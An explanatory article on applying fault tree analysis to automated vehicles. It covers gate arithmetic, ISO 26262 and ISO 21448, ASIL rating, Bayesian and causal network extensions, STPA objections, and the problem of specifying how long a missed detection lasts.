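# Fault tree analysis of automated vehicles, with combined failures and timing

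## Fault trees, driving software and the safety standards

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for finding how a system can reach an unwanted state. An analyst picks one unwanted event, identifies what could directly cause it, and repeats this for each cause until the events are simple enough not to need further analysis. Logic gates connect the levels, so the diagram shows which combinations of these basic events are enough to cause the unwanted one. H. A. Watson devised the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962, during a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. Boeing helped extend it to the whole of Minuteman II and, from about 1966, applied it to civil aircraft. The nuclear and chemical industries adopted it later.

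Fault tree analysis is hard to apply to an automated vehicle, because the vehicle can drive into an obstacle with every part in working order if the software fails to recognise what the camera recorded. One unrecognised image rarely matters, but a second or two of them can end in a collision, and several components may be wrong during that time.

### Reading a fault tree

The unwanted event at the head of the diagram is the top event. The events at the foot, which the analyst does not break down further, are basic events. Here is a small tree for a vehicle with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses:

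```
Vehicle fails to brake for an obstacle
└─ OR
   ├─ Brakes fail
   └─ Both sensors miss the obstacle
      └─ AND
         ├─ Camera misses the obstacle
         └─ Lidar misses the obstacle
```

Trees of this kind mostly use three gates. The formulas below apply when the inputs fail independently, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The voting gate formula also requires all inputs to have the same probability p.

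| Gate | Its output occurs when | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every input occurs | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| OR | at least one input occurs | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |
| k-out-of-n (voting) | at least k of the n inputs occur | sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ |

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For an OR gate, adding small probabilities gives nearly the same answer as the full formula, and any error is conservative because the sum overestimates the probability of failure. Unlike these three gates, others depend on the order or timing of failures.

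A cut set is any set of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. In the small tree, brake failure alone is one minimal cut set, and a camera miss combined with a lidar miss is the other. Brake failure combined with a camera miss is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because brake failure alone is enough. Analysts look first for minimal cut sets with one event, since each is a single failure that causes the top event.

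Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one approach to an obstacle the brakes fail with probability 0.00001, the camera misses the obstacle with probability 0.01 and the lidar misses it with probability 0.02. The AND gate gives the probability that both sensors miss it, 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The OR gate gives a total of 1 − (0.99999 × 0.9998), or about 0.00021, roughly one approach in 4,800. The sensor pair accounts for about 95% of that. Making the brakes ten times as reliable would therefore reduce the total only to 0.000201, whereas halving the camera's miss rate would reduce it to 0.00011.

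The fault tree needs a voting gate if the designers add a radar and let the vehicle brake only when at least two of the three sensors report an object. They might do this to prevent braking for objects that are not there. Detection then fails if at least two sensors miss. If each sensor has a miss probability of 0.01, the probability of failure is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. If one report were enough for braking, detection would fail only if all three sensors missed, which has a probability of one in a million.

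All of these calculations assume that the failures are independent. If thick fog causes most of the camera's misses, and the lidar also misses half of the obstacles that the camera misses, the AND branch of the first tree rises 25-fold, from 0.0002 to 0.005, even though the diagram of the tree stays the same.

For hardware, engineers usually start from a failure rate λ. If the rate is constant, the probability that a part fails within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The usual unit in electronics is the FIT, one failure per billion hours of operation. A chip rated at 100 FIT fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so it has about a one in a thousand chance of failing over 10,000 hours of driving. The FIT works well enough for chips but poorly for object detectors, whose misses depend far more on what is in front of the vehicle than on how many hours they have run.

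### From the sensor to the brakes

The small tree treats "camera misses the obstacle" as one event, although a lot of software runs between the camera and the brakes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) divides the functions of a driving system into perception, prediction, planning and control. Krzysztof Czarnecki works at the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima at the car-parts maker DENSO. Their method is the main worked example below.

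Perception starts with the sensors, which deliver a new frame of data many times a second. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions and sizes. The tracker links these lists over time by matching each object to the same object in the previous frame. It also estimates the object's speed and keeps it on the list for a short while if the detector loses it. A prediction module estimates where the other road users will go. The planner chooses a path and a speed according to the driving policy, which is the set of rules for what the vehicle should do in a given situation. A controller then converts that plan into commands for the brakes, the steering and the motor.

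The object detector is almost always a neural network, and the prediction module often is too. Trackers and controllers commonly rely on conventional filtering mathematics. Planners range from hand-written rules to trained networks. Some manufacturers train one large network to go from camera images to a planned path, which leaves an analyst fewer internal boundaries at which to look for errors. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the familiar weaknesses of machine learning in perception and planning: biased or incomplete training data, unpredictable reactions to new events, and inconsistent outputs for nearly identical inputs. None of these weaknesses involves a part breaking down. A reviewer can check conventional code against its specification but can't check the detector the same way, because nobody can write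 a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

### Fault, error, failure and harm

A fault tree for a vehicle needs to distinguish between faults, errors, failures, hazardous behaviour and harm, which everyday speech mixes up. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, such as a cracked solder joint or a mistake in the code. An error is a difference between a value the system has computed or measured and the true or correct value. A failure is the loss of a part's intended behaviour. Hazardous behaviour is an act or omission by the vehicle as a whole that can lead to harm, such as not braking for a stopped lorry. Harm means injury to people.

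Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that what counts as the correct value depends on the function. Perception has a ground truth, such as whether a lorry is there. Prediction has no ground truth, and a prediction module is in error when it leaves out a likely future, such as a turn that another car might plausibly make. A plan can only be judged better or worse against the desired policy.

The sequence from error to harm can also stop at any step. A tracker may fill in a missed detection. The vehicle may brake late but harder. The lorry may drive off in time. A fault tree that links "detector misses the lorry" directly to "collision" therefore overstates the danger of a single miss, and it does not show how many misses in a row would cause a collision.

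The chain can also begin with a functional insufficiency instead of a fault. This is either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, the specification may set too weak a braking level for a certain situation or too short a detection range for the roads on which the vehicle will drive, and the detector may miss too many obstacles. The insufficiency stays dormant until a triggering condition activates it, such as bad weather or an obstacle of unusual appearance. Road friction is not a triggering condition for a missed detection, because it does not change the camera image, but it can determine whether late braking is still sufficient.

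### Two standards for one vehicle

The car industry has split these causes between two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including software. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1, where the system helps with steering or speed, to level 5, where it does all the driving everywhere.

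The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains the split. ISO 26262 takes for granted that the intended function is safe, and looks for faults that make the system depart from it. A vehicle that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without any such fault, for instance because it cannot perceive the scene correctly or because its algorithms cope poorly with variations in the sensor data. The same non-braking vehicle can therefore fall under either standard, depending on the cause:

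| Why the vehicle does not brake | Standard |
|---|---|
| A circuit in the camera breaks | ISO 26262 |
| A coding mistake makes the tracker drop objects | ISO 26262 |
| The detector misses a pedestrian in fog | ISO 21448 |
| The specification sets too weak a braking level | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker tampers with the software | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) |

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is less clear than the table suggests. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. Weather and electromagnetic interference appear under both standards. The division is clearer for neural networks, since ISO lists the insufficiencies of AI algorithms only under ISO 21448. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

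Both standards call for an analysis of causes. In ISO 26262, the general requirements for this are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018). Clause 8 covers safety analyses, and Clause 7 covers dependent failures, in which one failure makes another more likely or a shared cause produces both. Fault trees are an established method for this work. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a vendor's guide and therefore a weak source, lists them among the qualitative methods and links quantitative analysis mainly to random hardware failures, for which rates are available.

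Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the search for causes. Under Clause 6, engineers first identify which vehicle behaviours are hazardous and how bad the consequences could be, without regard to causes. Under Clause 7, they identify which insufficiencies and triggering conditions could produce those behaviours, in the sensors, the planning algorithms and the actuators, and judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable. Adee, in a thesis on highly automated driving, notes that the standard refers to traditional methods such as fault tree analysis for this purpose. An annex in the superseded 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gave examples of how to adapt safety analyses to triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima start their own method from two gaps they see in the standard. In their reading, it suggests that engineers analyse the system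 architecture but gives no concrete method for doing so, and it has no means of specifying which sequences of missed detections are dangerous.

### Rating a hazard

Analysts must decide how much a fault tree's top event matters before they draw the tree. Under ISO 26262, they do this in the hazard analysis and risk assessment, which rates each hazardous event on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
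|---|---|---|
| Severity, S0 to S3 | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death |
| Exposure, E0 to E4 | E0: the driving situation is barely conceivable | E4: the situation is common |
| Controllability, C0 to C3 | C0: people can generally avoid the harm | C3: people can hardly avoid it, or not at all |

Between the extremes of severity, S1 stands for light to moderate injuries and S2 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive.

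The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The standard gives the levels in a table, which a simple sum reproduces. If none of the classes is zero, their numbers can be added. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a driverless car might fail to brake for stationary traffic on a motorway. Severity is S3, and controllability is probably C3, since no driver is there to step in and the people in the queue can do little. If the analyst rates the situation as common (E4), the sum is 10 and the level is D. A rating of E3 lowers the level to C, so the result can depend on one judgement about how often cars meet stationary traffic.

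The ASIL determines how rigorous the development must be and also sets a numerical target for random hardware failures. The usual target is fewer than 10 FIT for violations of the safety goal at ASIL D, and fewer than 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. Fault trees are one way to show that a design meets such a target, because an engineer can enter the failure rate of each part at the bottom of the tree and calculate the rate of the event at the top.

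ISO 21448 borrows severity, exposure and controllability but does not assign ASILs. If a hazard rates S0 or C0, its risk counts as reasonable and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the process, the engineers estimate how likely the hazard is and compare the risk with acceptance criteria they set beforehand. ISO's 2021 draft gave the example of a limit of one accident per set number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. The engineers therefore still need a probability, but they have no supplier's data sheet to provide the failure rates.

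### Current editions and rules

As of December 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, though its replacement is well advanced. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guideline volume, and a ballot on Part 8. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is also current. Its revision is at a much earlier stage, having entered study as a working draft on 3 July 2026.

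The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, names fault tree analysis as an accepted but optional method. The approval authority must inspect the manufacturer's safety approach both from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. That approach "may be based on" failure mode and effect analysis, which works upward from the failure of each part; fault tree analysis; system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions; or any similar process. The authority also checks how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit. These tests cover one unit at a time, so combinations of failures are left mostly to the manufacturer's own analysis.

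The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change the wording on fault trees. It also kept a requirement that assessors be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 document that ISO 21448 has since replaced. The German car industry association's guide to risk analysis, VDA (2025), includes fault tree analysis among its methods, along with hazard and operability studies and system-theoretic process analysis.

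The vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. According to the meeting reports collected with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A fault tree can serve as evidence in a safety case if the manufacturer can defend its events and numbers.

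## Conventional fault trees for automated vehicles

A conventional fault tree for an automated vehicle usually follows the vehicle's architecture, with a branch for each subsystem listing the ways it can go wrong. How much an engineer can learn from the tree depends on where its numbers come from and what a line between two boxes means, which the drawing doesn't show.

### A collision tree with 29 basic events

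Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, built such a tree at the University of Ottawa, with a collision as the top event. They took its structure from published studies and expert opinion. In outline it looks like this:

```
Collision
└─ OR
   ├─ Sensors: all 5 fail together (AND)
   ├─ Perception
   │  ├─ 8 events, each sufficient alone
   │  └─ 3 pairs of events, both needed (AND)
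   ├─ Decision-making: 3 events, each sufficient alone
   ├─ Motion control: 3 events, each sufficient alone
   └─ External influences: 4 events, each sufficient alone
```

The perception branch covers sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors), object recognition, tracking and localisation (estimating the vehicle's own position). The decision-making branch includes a delayed response to an obstacle, and the motion control branch includes a brake failure. The external influences are weather, road conditions, communication failure and cyberattack.

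Eighteen of the 29 basic events can each cause a collision alone. Dai and Kantarci also list three minimal cut sets of two events, all of them in perception:

- data misalignment together with coordinate frame errors
- low confidence scores together with edge case limitations
- data association errors, in which the tracker matches a detection to the wrong object, together with drift in the tracking output

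The AND gate over the sensors adds a fourth combination, in which the camera, lidar, radar, GPS receiver and inertial measurement unit all fail at the same time.

This structure implies several things about the vehicle even before numbers are assigned. Because one gate joins all five sensors, losing the camera, the lidar and the radar does not lead to a collision as long as the GPS receiver still works. A wrong coordinate frame, which could place a pedestrian in the next lane, is harmless unless the data are also misaligned. Detecting an object that is not there is enough by itself to cause a collision. An engineer could dispute each of these points, and the method has the merit of making them easy to find.

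Dai and Kantarci limited the collision rate to 100 FIT, the usual hardware target for ASIL B. They acknowledge that the target is for random hardware failures and that they apply it "notionally" to hardware and software together. Over an assumed 10,000 hours of operation, this limit corresponds to a collision probability of 0.001. They then assigned failure rates to the basic events at random, keeping the total at 100 FIT.

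Nearly all of that total comes from the 18 single causes. Data misalignment has a rate of 5.45 FIT and coordinate frame errors 4.82 FIT, so over 10,000 hours their probabilities are 0.0000545 and 0.0000482. The probability that both occur is about 2.6 in a billion, some 20,000 times smaller than that of a typical single cause. The five-sensor combination has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Both results hold only if the events are independent.

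### Turning the tree into a Bayesian network

Dai and Kantarci converted the tree into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable, arrows connect variables that depend directly on one another, and every node carries probabilities. The conversion is mechanical. Each event in the tree becomes a node with two states, occurred or not occurred. A basic event keeps its probability, which now serves as the prior, meaning the probability before any evidence arrives. Each gate becomes a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of the output for every combination of inputs. With two inputs, the tables contain only zeros and ones:

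| Input A | Input B | Probability of output, OR gate | Probability of output, AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not occur | did not occur | 0 | 0 |
| occurred | did not occur | 1 | 0 |
| did not occur | occurred | 1 | 0 |
| occurred | occurred | 1 | 1 |

The attraction of a network is that an analyst can calculate in both directions, from causes to effects and from an observed effect back to its likely causes. The backward calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

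P(event | evidence) = P(evidence | event) × P(event) / P(evidence)

Suppose the evidence is that a collision has happened. A failure to detect an existing object has a rate of 6.46 FIT, so its prior is 0.0000646. In this tree it always causes a collision, so P(evidence | event) is 1. Its updated probability is 1 × 0.0000646 / 0.001, or about 6.5%. Data misalignment causes a collision only in combination with another event, and the same calculation raises its probability only from 0.0000545 to about 0.0000571. For an event that causes a collision by itself, the updated probability is just its share of the 100 FIT.

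As a check, Dai and Kantarci calculated the collision probability with both the fault tree and the network, and got 0.001 each time. The match confirms that the conversion preserved the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence about a vehicle. They chose a network largely because it can represent dependence between events, but a network converted gate by gate contains no more dependence than the original tree. To represent more, an analyst has to add an arrow between events or replace the zeros and ones that encode the gates with other probabilities.

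### Where the 46 FIT come from

The main result is that perception contributes 46.06 FIT, almost half the total, which makes it the largest source of collision risk. (One passage gives 40.06, evidently a misprint.) The 46.06 FIT is the sum of the rates of the eight perception events that can each cause a collision alone. The table compares each group's sum with what it would be if all 18 single causes of collision had the same rate, 5.56 FIT.

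| Group | Basic events | Sufficient alone | Reported sum, FIT | Even split, FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perception | 14 | 8 | 46.06 | 44.4 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 3 | 18.85 | 16.7 |
| Motion control | 3 | 3 | 16.16 | 16.7 |
| External influences | 4 | 4 | 18.93 | 22.2 |
| Total | 29 | 18 | 100 | 100 |

Perception ranks highest because Dai and Kantarci divided it into more events. If they had merged the three localisation events into one, perception would have six of 16 single causes, and an even split would give it 37.5 FIT, although the vehicle would be unchanged. The sensors add no single causes because they are under an AND gate.

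The ranking of individual events has the same weakness. Dai and Kantarci identify misclassification (6.56 FIT) and failure to detect existing objects (6.46 FIT) as critical, but the rates were allocated at random, and these two are only about one FIT above an even share. They also repeated the inference ten times and gave 95% intervals. They suggest that the wide intervals for the sensors may come from environmental influences, calibration problems or gradual wear, but random rates cannot support that explanation. The intervals more probably reflect scatter between repetitions.

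Perception may well be the weakest part of a real vehicle, but this calculation could not have shown that. The figures are easier to defend as a budget of target rates that designers should meet, which is how Dai and Kantarci also present them. Even so, a supplier who has to keep undetected objects below 6.46 FIT would want to know why that limit was chosen.

The probabilities of some events can be measured. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, drew a tree for the control software of an automated Renault Mégane. One of its hazards is that the car departs from the speed limit or the planned path. They measured event probabilities of 0.0001 to 0.002 in experiments. They then turned the tree into software that supervises the car while it drives and moves it to a safe state when a hazard appears. But the experiments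 took place under nominal conditions, so the probabilities are of little use for estimating how often the events occur in fog or glare.

Carlson, of Edge Case Research, proposed in conference slides that engineers measure the events halfway up the fault tree. These events happen far more often than collisions, so simulation can estimate their rate long before a meaningful collision rate is available. The slides promote a product and do not test the idea, but they identify the part of the tree where data are easiest to get.

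The Ottawa tree also lacks an AND gate that seems necessary. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a collision requires a perception error and a potentially dangerous traffic situation at the same time. Without an AND gate joining the two, an error on an empty road counts as a collision. For each of two types of error, the paper multiplies the error rate by the probability of being in such a situation, then adds the results to get the collision rate. With invented numbers, a vehicle that overlooks the car ahead once in 1,000 hours and is in a dangerous situation 1/500 of the time would collide once in 500,000 hours. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful, because heavy traffic both hides objects from the sensors and leaves less room to brake.

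### Trees for parking and for fleets

A fault tree can be useful without probabilities. Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, used one to write safety requirements for automated valet parking, in which a driverless car and a management system in the garage share the task. Their nine safety goals include preventing collisions with people (ASIL C). The top event is the violation of a goal, which occurs if anything goes wrong in sensing, planning or acting. Sensing goes wrong if the system mismeasures an object, is mistaken about whether it exists, or misclassifies it. Negating each event in the tree gives a requirement, so "fails to detect an object" becomes a requirement to detect objects within a certain area.

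The numbers in some of these requirements follow from geometry. A German traffic lane is at least 2.75 m wide and a vehicle at most 2.50 m, which leaves 12.5 cm on each side. Schönemann and colleagues divide that equally between the error in the car's own position and the error in the object's position, so each must stay below 6.25 cm. They calculate the sensor range for the worst case, in which the automated car and a human-driven car approach head-on, both at 30 km/h. Together the cars cover 8.3 m before the automated one brakes. The human driver takes another 1.2 seconds to start braking and covers 10 m in that time. The two cars' braking distances add up to 8.7 m, and a 0.5 m margin brings the total to 27.5 m.

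This is more informative than a random failure rate, because a reader can check every step. The method does not suit every goal, though. Schönemann and colleagues note that secure communication between car and garage does not fit the pattern of sensing, planning and acting.

In *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis from the vehicle to the company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis. They began with an event sequence diagram, which branches from one situation through a series of yes/no questions. For a taxi driving without passengers, the questions include whether the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for, whether it performs the right fallback manoeuvre and, if it does not, whether a remote operator sends the right command. The branches end in outcomes ranging from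 a completed trip to a risk of collision.

A fault tree then explains one of the "no" answers, in which the operator fails to notice that a fallback is necessary and to plan it. Its seven lowest events include a failed self-diagnosis, poor connectivity in the area, a malfunctioning perception system and an operator who does not follow the procedure. Correa-Jullian and colleagues trace several of these events to the maintenance centre, which a tree of the vehicle alone would leave out. They give no probabilities because data are lacking. They also assume that only one thing interrupts each trip, so the diagram excludes a vehicle fault that occurs while the weather is getting worse.

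### Adding driving conditions

Dai and Kantarci's tree includes weather as a basic event with a rate of 4.48 FIT, or once in 223 million hours. Bad weather is more common than that, so the event must mean weather that causes a collision. The tree gives this a single rate and doesn't model how fog or rain leads to a collision. Several groups have tried to model that process, mostly for the analysis that ISO 21448 requires.

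#### Conditions as gates

In *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*, Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020) developed an environment fault tree, using a conceptual system for driving on German motorways as their example. They first applied keywords such as "no", "too late" and "stopped too soon" to the vehicle's manoeuvres and functions, and asked what each deviation would do to the vehicle. They then used the tree to trace a hazard back through the functions to the sensors. Driving conditions enter the tree through inhibit gates, whose output occurs only if the input occurs while a stated condition holds. For example, an error in the lidar data might reach the planner only in fog.

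In one scenario from this work, the vehicle drives through fog, which impairs the lidar, and enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras. A much slower car then cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar. These three conditions can be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone.

For each condition, Kramer and colleagues estimate an exposure e, the probability of meeting the condition in an hour of driving, and an error rate μ, the probability that the error passes up the tree when the condition is present. If nobody knows the error rate, they set it to 1, the most pessimistic value. For a hazard H in a basic scenario Z, they calculate the bound

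P(H and Z) ≤ P(Z) × sum over the cut sets of (product of all μ × e in the cut set)

The calculation also works in reverse. If regulators set a maximum probability p for the hazard and there are n cut sets, each cut set has to satisfy

product of its μ ≤ p / (n × P(Z) × product of its e)

In an example with invented values, the maximum is 10⁻⁷ per hour, there are ten cut sets, the scenario probability is 0.1, and the exposures are 0.01 for fog and 0.02 for tunnels. The product of the two error rates can then be at most 0.0005. If the lidar error gets through in one foggy case in 20, the camera error can get through in at most one tunnel in 100.

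This gives developers of a perception system a target based on the driving conditions, which the ASIL B budget could not provide. Multiplying the terms gives an upper bound only if the conditions do not tend to occur together, so Kramer and colleagues add an analysis of common causes. The exposures still have to come from traffic data, catalogues or expert judgement.

#### Deficiencies as boxes

Marc Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, extended component fault trees in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (2022). In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, which connects failures at its inputs and faults inside it to failures at its outputs. Joining outputs to inputs according to the system design produces the complete tree, and a component's part can be reused in another project. Zeller added deficiencies and measures against them as new elements. A deficiency is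 a functional insufficiency combined with its triggering condition, such as a camera network that misses pedestrians in low light.

Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* applies this to a small rover that brakes automatically. The rover measures distance with ultrasonic sensors and recognises pedestrians with a neural network. Zeller analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and used the minimal cut sets to find combinations of failures and deficiencies that still lacked a countermeasure.

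Zeller acknowledges that there was not yet a way to give deficiencies a probability, and that in some cases it is better to show the insufficiency and the triggering condition separately. For example, if an analyst draws one deficiency for the camera and another for the lidar, and does not show fog separately as a trigger of both, the two appear in the tree as unrelated events. A more recent proposal, *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025), uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree, so light fog and thick fog need not be the same event.

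#### Conditions as causes with a probability

In a Bayesian network, a condition can have several levels, and it can change the probability of an event without determining whether the event happens, as a gate would. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a follow-up study, applies this to object detection. Dai drew a fault tree with ten basic events, converted it to a Bayesian network, gave weather and occlusion four levels each, and added arrows from both to the event "failure to detect objects". Some of the probabilities came from running a detector on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and the rest came from the literature and expert judgement.

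Given that detection has failed, the probability of adverse weather rises from 37.78% to 45.76%, and that of occlusion from 49.50% to 58.72%. The higher figures are the probabilities that each condition was present when detection failed. Dai describes them as contributions to failure, but they add up to more than 100%, and adverse weather is often present when nothing fails. The increase is more informative because, by Bayes' theorem, it means that detection is about 1.2 times as likely to fail in adverse weather as it is on average.

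The structure of the fault tree may explain why this effect is weak. Weather and occlusion are both single points of failure in the tree, so either one is enough to make detection fail. If the tree is taken literally, these two causes alone would make detection fail about 69% of the time (1 − 0.6222 × 0.505) with the starting probabilities above. When failure is that common, learning that it has happened changes very little. Rain makes a missed detection more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and an OR gate cannot represent that.

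In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) replaced the gates with tables of probabilities and required every arrow to run from cause to effect. In an ordinary Bayesian network, an arrow may run either way as long as the probabilities are right. The causal direction matters when an engineer wants to predict the effects of a design change.

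Their example is image brightness. Detection tends to be better in bright images, which suggests brightening the images before the detector processes them. But weather affects both brightness and detection. Invented numbers show how this can mislead. Let the weather be clear 80% of the time and foggy 20%, and let half of all images be bright and half of medium brightness:

| | Misses in clear weather | Misses in fog | Share taken in clear weather | Misses observed overall | Misses if all images had this brightness |
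|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright images | 5% | 12% | 95% | 5.35% | 6.4% |
| Medium images | 4% | 10% | 65% | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Bright images look better in the observed data only because most of them come from clear days. To find the effect of changing the brightness, the analyst keeps the weather as it is, which gives the last column. In Judea Pearl's notation, the observed figure is P(miss | bright) and the figure in the last column is P(miss | do(bright)). In Gansch and colleagues' example, the adjustment based on the correlation raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while the one based on the causal analysis lowers it to 5.39%.

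They also modelled a perception system with two sensors, both as a fault tree and as a causal network. In the tree, occlusion and traffic density are independent, whereas in the network heavy traffic causes occlusion. They ranked four triggering conditions by Birnbaum importance, which measures how much the probability of the top event changes when a basic event changes. Occlusion came third in the tree and first in the network. Without heavy traffic, one of the two sensors in the tree could never fail, so the tree gave a miss rate of zero. In the network, removing heavy traffic only reduced the miss rate by a factor of 3.6.

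The data do not come from a real system, so these results illustrate the method but don't rank real dangers. Experts still supply the structure of the network. Learning it from data is hard because the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with the number of variables (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2023). Real data have supplied the probabilities in at least one case. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023), a network with probability tables learned from lidar recordings predicted the rate of missed objects with roughly 75% accuracy. The test used the training data, so accuracy on new roads could be lower.

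A line between two boxes thus means something different in each of these methods:

| Method | What a link from A to B means | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fault tree | A is enough for B, alone (OR) or with the other inputs (AND) | failure rates or a budget |
| Environment fault tree | A leads to B if a driving condition holds, and then with a certain error rate | traffic data, catalogues, judgement |
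| Component fault and deficiency tree | as in a conventional tree, but A may be an insufficiency with its trigger | none yet |
| Ordinary Bayesian network | knowing A changes the probability of B | data and judgement |
| Causal Bayesian network | changing A changes the probability of B | tables from data, arrows from experts |

Confusing these meanings leads to bad decisions. An engineer who reads the fourth row as the fifth will brighten the images.

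### Accidents in which no component fails

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) rests on a different account of accidents, and its supporters object to fault trees in general. It treats safety as a property of the whole system. Accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components or badly coordinated control, even if every component does what its designers specified. For example, a driverless taxi might detect a problem and start to pull over, while a remote operator watching a slightly delayed picture sends a command that takes it back into the lane. The taxi, the operator and the radio link have all worked as intended, so a fault tree built only from failed parts would omit this accident.

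One reply is that an event in a fault tree need not be a failure. The car industry has accepted the objection's premise. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), work on ISO 21448 began because engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 saw that a vehicle could violate a safety goal with no failure in any of its systems. Kramer and colleagues include such causes in their fault trees, as does Zeller. An analyst could likewise add "operator's command conflicts with fallback manoeuvre" as a basic event.

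The reply works for insufficiencies inside one component. It works less well for interactions, because the analyst has to think of the conflict before drawing the box, and fault trees include no method for finding it. STPA does include one, in which the analyst takes each control action in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. Feedback is also hard to represent in a fault tree, because a tree has no loops. For example, the operator's command changes what the vehicle does, which changes what the operator sees next.

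Correa-Jullian and colleagues concede that static diagrams represent changing situations poorly, but defend them as a first step because industry knows them well and many standards build on them. A better argument for keeping fault trees is that they can combine probabilities. The acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 call for an estimate of how likely a hazard is, whereas STPA produces safety constraints and requirements. Kramer and colleagues first find hazards with keywords borrowed from STPA, then combine their causes in a tree. The objection is therefore strong against relying on a tree to discover hazards, but weaker against using one to organise hazards that engineers have already found.

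### A missed detection without a duration

Several of the trees described so far have a box for an undetected object, but none specifies how long the object stays undetected. Schönemann and colleagues come close, since they derive a sensor range from reaction times and braking distances and require the planner to meet strict deadlines. For missed objects, however, they require only that the system "shall have an ASIL-dependent false positive and false negative rate", without giving a number or a time period.

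The omission makes the box's probability almost meaningless. In Dai and Kantarci's tree, an existing object goes undetected about once in 155 million hours. The example network of Gansch and colleagues has a miss rate of 5.5%. A detector with that rate, checking ten frames a second for an object that is always in view, would miss it nearly 2,000 times an hour. The two rates differ by a factor of about 300 billion, yet both could be reasonable, because one is for misses that end in a collision and the other is for misses in a single frame.

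Labelling both events "fails to detect object" leaves out what happens between them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe errors by their pattern over time. A tracker can bridge a gap in detections of two or three frames, and the vehicle brakes normally. If the gap lasts two seconds at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 28 m towards the obstacle without braking.

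## Defining dangerous vehicle behaviour by its duration

How long a vehicle can safely go without braking depends on how far away the obstacle is and how hard the vehicle can brake afterwards. A top event such as "vehicle fails to brake for an obstacle" therefore needs a size and a duration.

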